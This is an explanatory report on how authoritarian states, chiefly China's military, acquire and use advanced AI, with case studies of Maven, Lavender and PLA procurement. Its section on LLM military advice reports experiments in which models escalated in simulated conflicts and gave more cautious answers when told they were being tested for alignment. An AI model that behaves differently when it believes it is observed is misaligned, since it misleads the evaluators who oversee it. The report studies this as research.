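# Military and surveillance uses of advanced AI by authoritarian states, and whether access to frontier models changes what they can do

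## What is advanced AI in military and police work, and what does access to it mean?

Armies and police forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out objects and faces in images, combine data from many sensors, steer drones, and read and write text. Authoritarian governments buy and build such systems for war and watching their own people. Many of the strongest chips and models come from American companies, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Analysts, chipmakers and legislators disagree about how much those restrictions limit what armies and police forces can do.

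In May 2025 a research laboratory of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, asked suppliers for sixteen Nvidia H100s. American companies may not sell these AI processors to China without a licence. The laboratory wanted to use them with two Chinese language models, DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B, to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics (roughly, how an object shows up on radar and heat sensors). McFaul and Bresnick reported the request in April 2026 in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, after reading thousands of PLA procurement documents at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre in Washington.

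Without its sixteen H100s, the laboratory could still have downloaded both models and run them on older Nvidia cards, rented machines or Huawei's processors. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of two H100s. Sixteen are plenty for a research group, while building a leading model from scratch takes thousands. But DeepSeek also trained its models on American-designed chips, as McFaul and Bresnick point out. Without those, the laboratory might have had a weaker model to download, or the same model later.

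### Kinds of AI, and where they run

Image-recognition software learns from large sets of labelled pictures to identify what a new picture contains, such as a tank or a number plate. To recognise a face, it converts the face into a string of numbers and looks for close matches in a database. Chinese firms were strong in this field before ChatGPT existed. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk as dominating the world market for face recognition between 2020 and late 2022. A Chinese police bureau therefore did not need a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time) to recognise faces on camera.

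Data fusion software takes inputs such as a radar track, a satellite image and an intercepted radio signal, identifies which of them concern the same object, and combines them into a single, continuously updated picture. A decision-support system uses that picture to propose assessments, targets or plans to a human commander.

Large language models (LLMs) are newer. Developers train them on very large amounts of text, often with images as well, and the same model can translate, summarise, write code and reason across subjects. An agent is an LLM that can use tools. It breaks a task into steps, runs other programs, reads the results and continues. LLMs appeal to buyers because one system can do many jobs. In August 2025, one PLA unit asked for a single DeepSeek-based system to translate, extract key information, answer questions, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. With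 older methods, most of those jobs would have needed a separate program.

Building a model and using it make very different demands on compute, or processing power. Training a frontier model, which means setting its parameters, takes thousands of advanced chips for weeks or months. Inference, which means running the finished model, takes little compute per answer. A modest server can serve an office, but a national police service or a large team of agents working around the clock also needs a great deal of hardware.

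Where a model runs also limits how large it can be. A data centre can hold the largest models, but a drone that depends on a data centre loses access to the model when an enemy jams its radio link. Onboard processing, or running the model on the drone, camera or vehicle itself, removes the need for that link but puts tight limits on size and power. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, specialists at a PLA artillery academy judged DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small autonomous platforms. The software that helps a drone hold a target can therefore be quite different from the model that drafts a staff report, and a limit on one need not affect the other.

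### Four routes of access

A government or army that wants advanced AI from abroad can get chips, use a foreign model online, download a model's weights, or train its own model on a foreign model's answers. Outsiders can block some of these routes much more easily than others.

Chips are physical goods, so a government can refuse to license their export. Washington has gone back and forth on how much to refuse. In December 2025 the Trump administration opened a licensing path for Nvidia's H200, under a rule that requires certification that the chips will not serve military purposes, according to the House Select Committee on China. This certification is only as reliable as the checks behind it, because a civilian data centre can do military work without moving its chips. Renting is harder to stop than buying. In July 2024 a PLA unit sought 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer cluster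 from a supplier able to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 processors. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced a Cloud Security Act, arguing that export controls cover the sale of advanced chips but let foreign customers rent them remotely. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), the bill would still leave cloud companies to decide whether to report suspected misuse.

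Developers have the most control over a model when people use it online. The model stays on the company's servers, and the company can refuse or close an account. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, does not offer commercial access in China or to firms that Beijing controls. Users get around such bans with proxies and false accounts, so a company can limit this access but not eliminate it. Military users also have a reason to avoid online models, because every question they ask goes to a foreign company's computers.

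Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can copy them and run them on their own machines, and no one can recall the copies. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reported that a Chinese military notice from May 2026 required four model families (DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and MiniMax) to work entirely on an internal network with no internet connection. Downloaded weights make that possible. Users can also adapt and rename a model until its origin is hard to trace, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put the cost of stripping the safeguards from one leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of compute. A developer or its government can only withhold the next release. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, which would affect buyers in Moscow or Tehran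 but not the PLA.

Distillation means training one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, stores the answers (ideally with the reasoning that led to them) and trains the smaller model to reproduce them. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, considered outside models unsuitable for classified information, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code and trained a Chinese model on them. The Chinese model then ran wholly inside military networks. Reuters found the case in a review of more than 80 papers and patents, published in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). A company can watch for bulk questioning of its model and ban the accounts behind it, but it can't retrieve answers already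 collected. Engineers also distil their own models to make them small enough for a drone, which outsiders can't control.

### Which states, and which forces

This report calls a state authoritarian if the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group that scores political systems, classifies it as a closed or electoral autocracy, so that the label does not depend on who is speaking. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for its executive and lacks basic conditions of democracy such as free expression. An electoral autocracy holds such elections, but they are not free or fair enough to count as democratic. *Democracy Report 2026* lists China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman as closed autocracies, and Russia and Iran as electoral autocracies, though Iran's margin of error extends into the closed category. The definition covers 92 countries, including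 India and Hungary, so we can infer little from the label alone about how a government uses AI.

In China the main bodies are the PLA and the public security organs (the police and the Ministry of Public Security above them). Their external and internal work overlap. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) found PLA requests for tools to monitor populations and digital devices alongside requests for targeting software. Russia's armed forces answer to its Ministry of Defence, while the Federal Security Service (FSB) and the Interior Ministry's police deal with dissent at home. Iran has both a regular army and the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which runs much of the country's missile and drone force and helps put down protests through its Basij militia.

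The PLA calls modernisation centred on AI "intelligentization". Chinese leaders describe it as the third phase of modernisation. Mechanization brought in modern machines, informatization brought in networks and data, and intelligentization adds AI to analyse the data, so that commanders decide faster and strike more precisely. The PLA is still working on the last two phases together. China's state defence conglomerates have struggled to supply the technology, as Probasco and colleagues explain. The PLA has turned increasingly to commercial firms, which makes the progress of civilian AI companies such as DeepSeek relevant to its modernisation.

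### Added capability

Added capability is what a force can do with a given model or chip that it could not do with the best substitute it can get. If a PLA translator can use Qwen, an American model adds only the difference in quality between the two, which may be small for routine documents. Other substitutes may be significantly worse. A laboratory limited to slower chips may pay three times as much for the same results, or run a third as many simulations in a year.

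The size of the gap changes over time. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. The lag has since shortened in some fields. An American developer reported in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company under US trade restrictions, could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Only five months earlier, that American model's developer had judged it too dangerous for general release. The House Homeland Security Committee cites the comparison to argue for tighter rules on Chinese models, but it is equally relevant to bans on American ones, because a user without access to Mythos Preview had to wait about five months for a model with similar ability in this one skill. That delay could matter a lot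 to a cyber unit trying to exploit flaws before defenders repair them, but hardly at all to a police bureau that wants help with its paperwork.

### Stages of evidence

Public claims about military and police AI often run together a wish, a demonstration and a working system. Four stages keep them apart:

- Requested. A buyer has published a request for proposal (RFP), a notice that describes what it wants and invites bids. The PLA issued a tender in November 2024 for AI-powered robot dogs to scout together and clear explosives. Reuters could not establish whether anyone delivered them, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*.
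- Prototyped. Someone has built the thing and shown it. In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that uses DeepSeek and can carry out combat-support operations on its own at 50 km/h, as TechCentral's *How Beijing's army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025) reported. An unveiling does not tell us whether any unit drives one.
- In service. A force uses the system in its ordinary work. Face-recognition cameras in Chinese cities passed this point years ago. DeepSeek in Chinese policing is a less certain case. The Jamestown Foundation describes most applications as pilots and the everyday use as mainly drafting documents, but for the everyday use it cites a book from 2024, before the R1 model that made DeepSeek famous.
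- Shown to have an effect. Someone has compared results with and without the system, and the difference shows up in battle losses, arrests, protests or some other outcome that matters. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek-based planner works through 10,000 combat scenarios in 48 seconds, against 48 hours for a conventional team, a figure that The Decoder relayed from Reuters. It measures speed in a laboratory. It doesn't tell us whether the plans are any good.

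Most of the public evidence on the People's Liberation Army (PLA) comes from requests for proposals (RFPs), which can both overstate and understate its use of AI. Many RFPs are small and have deadlines of three to six months, which looks more like experimenting than equipping an army, and some surely lead to nothing. Classified purchases never appear among them, so the PLA could be using a system without any public record of it.

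### From chips to effects

The case for restricting chips and models rests on a causal chain:

chips → models → systems bought → systems in service → effects on war or dissent

McFaul and Bresnick conclude that slowing China's commercial laboratories would also slow the PLA, because those laboratories build the country's best models, many of them on American-designed chips, and the PLA asks for those models by name. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that the Chinese military "simply can't rely" on American chips and does not need them. Huang has a financial interest in selling chips, and PLA notices requesting Nvidia's H100s and A100s show that at least some units want them. But McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they cannot tell from such notices how many American chips the PLA uses, and many of the notices they read require domestic technology.

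Each arrow can fail on its own. Chinese firms stockpiled chips before the 2022 controls, and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules, so the drop in legal sales did not at first make models much weaker. Distillation lets a developer gain some of a stronger model's ability with less compute than went into that model. A better model may add nothing to a system limited by its sensors or radio link, and a system that works in trials may go unused because officers don't trust it. Even a tool in daily use may not change the outcome of a battle or the number of people willing to protest. A restriction at the left end of the chain reduces harm at the right end only if every arrow between them holds, and there is less public evidence about the steps further to the right.

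## How can advanced AI help an army find and strike targets?

To destroy a mobile missile launcher, an army has to find it, confirm its identity and exact position, track it while it moves, choose a weapon and a moment, engage it, and assess the damage. Officers call these six steps the targeting cycle, or the kill chain. If the launcher stays in place for twenty minutes and the staff needs an hour to order a strike, the launcher will be gone before the strike arrives. AI can shorten the cycle and let the same staff work on many targets at once.

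This section draws on American and Israeli cases because they are the best documented. Both armies have used AI targeting systems in war, and officers, journalists and researchers have described them in enough detail to suggest what the technology could add to any army. The PLA publishes requests for targeting software but has no recent war in which to try it. Its press follows the American experience. For example, its news site, 中国军网 (China Military Online), has run an article on how the US military uses its Maven system to drive the US military's "intelligent" transformation.

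### What AI does at each step

The main difficulty in finding targets is the volume of images to search. American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than analysts could watch, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to view a single day of its images. Image-recognition software now searches the images first. In the American system, it draws a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* identifies the software as convolutional neural networks, a kind of image model that was standard years before ChatGPT. These models are small and specialised. A frontier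 model could label images too, but running one on every frame of every video feed would take far more compute, probably for little benefit.

To fix and track a target, staff have to match the picture with radar, intercepted signals and documents. They used to do this by hand, sometimes with printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded the American programme, Maven, said in March 2026 that analysts had spent 97% of their time gathering the data and 3% analysing it. Data fusion software replaces most of that work. Much of building it is ordinary software engineering, because someone has to convert each feed into a common format and put it on one map. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, told the journalist Katrina Manson for a book on the programme that LLMs can help by looking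 for patterns across thousands of detections over time.

Staff once had to move information by hand between eight or nine systems to choose a weapon and decide when to strike. The American software now ranks the available aircraft and missiles by time to strike, distance and fuel. A conventional algorithm can do this ranking well. But staff at this step also read orders, rules of engagement and intelligence reports, weigh what the enemy intends, and write up courses of action. A frontier model can help most with these tasks because they involve working with language.

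AI plays a smaller role in the strike itself. A human orders the strike and the software passes the order to a firing unit, though some drones also carry a small model that recognises the target on the final approach. Analysts then assess the damage from new images of the site. Image models can mark what has changed, and an LLM can draft the report.

### Maven

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. Palantir's Maven Smart System puts the whole targeting cycle on one screen. A Pentagon official said in September 2026 that more than 100,000 people use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), up from about 20,000 in May 2025.

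The best-known measure of what the system adds comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), which describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed it through a series of exercises. With about 20 people, the corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that drew on more than 2,000 staff and was reputed to be the most efficient in American history. The comparison is between an exercise with practice targets and a real war, and outsiders can't check how the corps measured performance because the details of the system are secret. But even if the corps would really need ten times as many people, 200 would be doing the work of 2,000.

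Frontier LLMs can have contributed little to that result. Probasco's team finished its interviews in February 2024, and Palantir and Anthropic did not announce until November that they would bring Claude to classified networks. CSIS describes Anthropic as the first frontier company to put its models there. Image recognition, data fusion and software that moves a request through the chain of command must account for nearly all of the gain. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced Maven's image models, told Manson that, roughly, computer vision made targeting ten times faster and LLMs made it another five times faster. Nobody has published the data behind either number.

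Faster targeting can also be less accurate. In tests with the 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Soldiers in the corps noticed that the algorithms got worse when the weather changed, and had to work with the developers to improve them.

Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, disputes CSIS's claim that Maven speeds up decisions without loss of rigour. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor told the American broadcaster NPR that he and his two friends were farm labourers driving home. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his account. If he is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle,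 and the mistake came afterwards, in identifying the people inside.

Shabibi also reports that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven arrived there in December 2017, and finds no evidence that the software reduced it. The number of strikes that used Maven is classified, so the rise may have had other causes. Still, the rise counts against the claim that AI had already made American strikes safer.

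### Claude and other LLMs in American operations in 2026

In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of Maven, a system that included Anthropic's LLM, Claude. CSIS estimates that this was ten times what was possible before Maven existed. The Washington Post, in a report reprinted as The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), called this the most advanced AI the US military had used in war. According to The Decoder's summary of press accounts, Maven suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It also recommended weapons based on stocks and past results, and assessed the legal grounds for a strike.

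These accounts credit the system as a whole and don't separate Claude's contribution from that of the image models and ranking software. Discussing AI's role in the campaign, Admiral Brad Cooper said that AI tools could turn work that took hours or days into seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision to shoot, according to RTÉ. Press reports also describe US forces using Claude, through an unspecified Palantir system, in the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Nobody has published a comparison with an operation that lacked the LLM, so how much a frontier model added to these campaigns is unknown.

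By then Anthropic and the Pentagon had fallen out. The company refused to allow "any lawful use" of Claude and kept its terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, which obliges military contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. A California judge found the label to be unlawful retaliation, Kelley (2026) reported in August in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. But in September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to revisit that 2–1 ruling (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

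OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since agreed to supply models for classified networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the military had depended on one AI vendor and could not easily start using another, because connecting a model to classified systems takes a lot of work. So even when several comparable models are on the market, a force's targeting staff may be able to use only one.

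### The Gospel and Lavender

Israel's systems show how AI can increase the number of targets an army produces. One of them, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), recommends buildings to strike. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli army, said the army had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, but its new AI-based targeting centre produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a late-2023 investigation by +972 Magazine, cites his account and interviews with seven current and former intelligence officers. One officer said a person looks over each target before an attack but need not spend much time on it.

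Lavender is software that rates how closely people resemble known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. +972 and its partner Local Call described it in April 2024, based on interviews with six intelligence officers, and the AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reproduces their investigation. Analysts gave the software data on known members, and it learned what they had in common, such as phone contacts or frequent changes of address. It then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100. The army set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets held 37,000 people.

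About two weeks into the war, officers checked several hundred of the names and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved the list for general use. For junior suspects, the officers said, the remaining check took about 20 seconds and served only to confirm that the target was a man.

The Israeli army denies this. Its reply to the Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It adds that analysts must examine each target independently and that the army has no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. The last claim seems to conflict with a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described software that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known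 militants. It is harder to establish how carefully analysts checked each name. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the systems.

The officers' figures are enough to work out what such a list saves and what it costs:

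- **Hours saved.** Gaza had about 2.3 million residents. If an analyst spent one minute on each, screening them all would take about 38,000 hours. The software does that part almost for free.
- **False positives.** If 10% of 37,000 names are wrong, the list contains 3,700 people who do not belong on it. That is only about one in 600 of the residents who were not militants. A system can be right about nearly every civilian and still list thousands of them, because there are so many more civilians than militants.
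- **Human checks.** Suppose a careful check of one name takes 30 minutes. The whole list then takes 18,500 hours, about half of what the software saved. Twenty analysts working ten hours a day would need three months. At 20 seconds a name they would finish in about a day, but a check of the target's sex cannot catch a man listed by mistake.

Most of the speed in the 20-second version therefore comes from dropping the check, which an army can do with or without good software.

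The 90% accuracy figure is also doubtful for the full list of 37,000 people. Ninety percent of 37,000 is 33,300, which is more than the roughly 30,000 members Israel said Hamas had, though Lavender also covered Islamic Jihad. One officer said that the software included police and civil defence workers under broader definitions, and that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days when it ran short of targets. The error rate in a sample taken at one threshold can't be assumed to hold at a lower one.

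Israeli officers have said this kind of scoring was in use in May 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It needed data on almost everyone in Gaza, which Israel had from years of surveillance. An authoritarian government with similar records on a population could build something like it without a frontier model.

### Errors and escalation when LLMs give military advice

An LLM that drafts courses of action can go wrong in ways an image model can't, such as by recommending escalation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reviews the main experiments on escalation. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play the leaders of rival countries in a simulated world. Peaceful actions were more common than hostile ones, but every model escalated at the start, and most occasionally chose violent or even nuclear action. Xu and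 colleagues got similar results in 2025 with twelve newer models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapts the same design to measure legal risk, moral harm and regional bias in the models' decisions.

More recent models also change their advice when they are told that someone is testing them. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to act as a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The prompt described the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost each as either low or high, and each model judged all 32 combinations ten times. The average score was 20.7. When Chupilkin added a sentence saying that this was a test of the model's alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3, and every model became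 less willing. Without that sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models. With it, the chance of success had the largest effect on only eight, and civilian victims mattered most for the other twelve.

A model could therefore be more cautious when an army tests it before buying than when its staff later use it. Chupilkin's panel included DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax, the four model families that a Chinese military notice named in May 2026, so this applies to the PLA as much as to the Pentagon. But the experiment differs greatly from real staff work. The models had five facts and had to answer with a number, whereas a targeting officer asks narrower questions and can demand the sources. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), a review, cites earlier work that describes LLMs as valuable for military decision support, but only as aids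 to human operators. These experiments don't show how often such aids mislead a trained staff.

### Does faster targeting mean greater military power?

Faster targeting makes an army more powerful only while targeting is the slowest part of the operation. The 18th Airborne Corps aims for 1,000 decisions an hour, counting both the targets it chooses and those it dismisses. At that pace, a staff would review 24,000 possible targets a day. If it dismissed nineteen out of twenty, it would still approve 1,200, more than the 1,000 that US forces are known to have struck on the first day in Iran. By 9 April they had struck more than 13,000 in total, according to US Central Command figures in Vision of Humanity, or a few hundred a day after the first day. Planners have the most time to prepare for the first day of a war, so the first-day total is weak evidence of how fast Maven can find new targets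 once the fighting has started.

A longer list of targets also requires more munitions. A senior Israeli officer said before the war that the army could, for the first time, produce targets faster than it attacked them. That lead did not last. An officer who used Lavender in the war said that they got through their targets very quickly and faced constant pressure for more. The officers also described a shortage of guided bombs. One said that these were too scarce and expensive to use on junior suspects, so the army dropped unguided ones on their homes. The army replies that the clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided. An army short of guided weapons can still attack a long list of targets with unguided ones, but these can bring down a whole building on the people inside.

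The targets software can find are not always the ones that matter. Senior Hamas officials went into tunnels, and the Gospel led the army to the homes of junior members. People in Gaza also changed phones constantly or passed them to relatives, which broke the link between a number and a person. An enemy who knows how the software detects targets can swap phones on purpose or put out decoy tanks. According to +972, the damage to Hamas's military infrastructure in northern Gaza appeared minimal in the first days of bombing, despite 2,687 strikes in five days.

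Commanders also have to judge how far to trust the output. According to the news site LLMBase, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then a senior Pentagon intelligence official, at first worried that Maven skipped crucial steps in targeting, but by 2024 he was praising it in public. An officer who shares his early doubts will redo the work by hand and lose the time saved. The Israeli officers described trusting the software too much and treating its output almost as an order. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

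An army's sensors and communications limit how much AI can help it find and strike targets. Much of Maven's benefit to the army came from giving artillery staff satellite images that had been hard for them to get. An army with few satellites or long-range drones would get less from the same software. Speed matters most against mobile launchers, ships and air defences, because a delay of a few minutes can give them time to move away before the strike arrives. A war between China and the United States would involve many such targets, but each side would also jam the other's radio links and attack the satellites that fast targeting depends on.

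## What AI is China's military buying, and how much of it is in use?

China's military wants software that speeds up the targeting cycle, much as the US military does. Probasco and colleagues at CSET worked from more than 9,000 AI-related PLA requests from 2023 and 2024 and found that most of those about targeting concerned the first three steps: finding a target, fixing its position and tracking it. A few concerned damage assessment. How to interpret the total number of requests depends on how the researchers chose the documents.

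### How CSET chose the documents

The researchers used a list of keywords and an LLM, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, to pick AI-related notices out of a larger collection. The LLM checked each document against a broad written definition, which covered anything that might involve building or using AI, hardware that could support it, and the collection, processing or labelling of data, but excluded medical systems. A data store or a virtual-reality trainer could therefore count. The set also mixes early notices of intent with full tenders, so one purchase may appear twice, and the total of more than 9,000 documents is not a count of AI systems.

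GPT-4.1-mini also translated the documents. The researchers checked some of the translations and read a large subset of the requests, consulting the original Chinese. They left most robots, vehicles, chips and satellites for later studies. They did not count requests by purpose because many notices were too vague to sort, so we know that the PLA published many requests about submarines, but not how many.

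Readers can't easily check the requests CSET quotes. The notices are no longer online, and CSET left out references to them because they are sensitive.

CSET found no request for a major weapons system. The PLA seems to use open notices to reach companies that have not worked for it before, and it presumably orders missiles and warships by other means. So the notices are most useful for studying small projects and commercial technology.

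### Submarines, satellites and deepfakes

Many of the requests concern the sea. American submarines tend to be harder to detect than Chinese ones, and they could play a large part in a war over Taiwan. PLA units asked for software to recognise a vessel from its sound, clean up weak sonar signals, help torpedoes home in on their targets and build 3D images of small underwater objects. Other requests covered background noise, salinity and the layers of water temperature that affect sonar, because the software needs a record of normal conditions to detect anything unusual. The PLA also wanted to track surface ships by combining data from many sensors, and to learn ordinary traffic patterns from the position signals that most vessels broadcast.

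Most of this work requires specialised models trained on sonar recordings or satellite images. A frontier LLM would probably add little. Good recordings of American submarines would help more, but they aren't publicly available.

For space operations, the PLA asked for algorithms to work out a satellite's orbit and orientation, detect changes in its orbit, and observe satellites in high orbits from lower ones. Such software would help a military attack satellites, but also avoid collisions. Probasco and colleagues caution that the notices were short, that "algorithm" could mean ordinary orbital mechanics, and that the Chinese word for "target" can also refer to any object a sensor detects.

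The PLA's more ambitious decision-support requests included systems that would gather news, social media posts and business data and predict unrest, political tension and natural disasters. At the tactical level, one unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once across more than 200 miles. CSET's researchers think the PLA wants such help partly because its leaders don't trust their own officers' judgement. But an officer who judges a battle badly may also judge the software's advice badly. The researchers warn that relying too much on these systems could make miscalculation more likely. Washington would also have to consider how Chinese software, as well as Chinese officials, might interpret an American warning.

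The deepfake requests depend much more on recent AI. Older software could edit a video, but generative models make it far cheaper to produce convincing fakes in many languages. One unit wanted a searchable library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages. The system would replace faces and heads in existing videos and generate new scenes with speech. Another request was for a deepfake detector with four separate models and three sets of test data. A third was for portable deepfake systems for use in Tibet, which CSET suggests would be used to manipulate public opinion there. The PLA also asked for an LLM to collect online material about people it might try to influence.

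Requests for base security were much more ordinary, covering face-recognition cameras, number-plate readers, fingerprint scanners and gates. One buyer wanted more than 1,000 cameras, more than 250 drones and more than 130 pairs of translation glasses. Another wanted visitor terminals that exchange data with a police network in real time. CSET found the requirements strikingly similar across notices, which suggests that units were buying an established type of product. This technology is older than ChatGPT, and the PLA is more likely to be using it routinely already than anything else on this list.

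The small budgets and the deadlines of three to six months also limit what suppliers can do. In six months a supplier can adapt an existing model to a new task, but can hardly develop and test a new way of detecting submarines at sea. Many notices also require bidders to have operated for at least three years. This excludes the newest companies, though an older firm can download a new company's open-weight model and build it into its own product.

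CSET's evidence shows only that the PLA requested these systems. CSET says the notices do not show whether suppliers produced anything that worked or whether the PLA adopted it.

### Who wins the contracts

A contract award is slightly better evidence than a request, because a supplier has agreed to do the work. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 notices of AI-related awards from the same two years. Military-civil fusion is Beijing's policy of using civilian industry for military ends. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. That total is a small fraction of China's military spending, which runs to several hundred billion dollars a year.

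In all, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The researchers looked closely at the 338 that won two or more. Of these, 243, or nearly three-quarters, were companies that reported no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions did.

Many commercial firms have entered the market, but mainly for small contracts. State-owned companies won $242.9 million in contracts with a published price, against $100.8 million for companies without reported state ownership. The state-owned companies' contracts averaged $747,340, more than four times the $170,048 average for the others. The organisations with the most contracts were also old partners of the PLA. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92, and China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of radars and command systems, won 90.

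"No reported state ownership" is also weak evidence that a company is independent of the state. The researchers relied on companies' own disclosures, and say that many of these companies almost certainly have indirect or informal ties to the state. The most successful of them, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation and another for decision support. It belonged to the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, when iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in iFlytek Digital to a group that ultimately benefited iFlytek's executives.

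The long list of small suppliers is a practical problem for Washington, because blacklisting the big state groups would miss most of them. The vast majority of the research institutions, and of the companies without reported state ownership, are not under American sanctions.

Awards rose by about a fifth, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. The data ends in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1, so it doesn't cover the rush of interest that followed.

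### Requests for language models

Over about six months in 2025, the Jamestown Foundation found dozens of PLA procurement documents for tools based on DeepSeek's models. The platform that carried them posts around 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million in six months, so only about one notice in 100,000 named DeepSeek. Other notices may involve LLMs without naming one. Reuters, in a report carried by the Taipei Times (2025), counted a dozen PLA tenders that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek and only one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen. The counts differ because each covers only the documents its researchers found.

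By 2026 the PLA was naming more developers:

| Date of notice | Models named | What the PLA wanted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Models for a military office network, open to local adaptation | IANS |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | A cyber range in Anhui province | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document drafting, flight-path analysis, image comparison | McFaul and Bresnick |
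| January 2026 | Qwen and DeepSeek | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | IANS |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Help with writing software and building agents on an internal network | IANS |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | IANS |
| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | A cyber range | IANS |

These are all requests, and the one from May 2026 is at an even earlier stage, since the PLA was only asking for comments on a planned project. Several of the uses would be familiar in any large office or hospital. In the August 2025 system, conventional software could already analyse flight paths, so the LLM would probably help most by letting an analyst ask a question in ordinary Chinese and get a written answer.

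The May 2026 project also suggests that the PLA does not want to depend on one developer. A system that works with four model families can use the others if one company falls behind or stops publishing its weights.

A cyber range is a closed network where people practise attacking and defending computers. Both cyber-range notices, published sixteen months apart, mention "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The second could be a later phase of the first project, a new attempt after it failed, or another unit copying the wording, so the notices are not reliable evidence of two independent systems. Ranges are also for training, and the congressional investigators who cited the second notice identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

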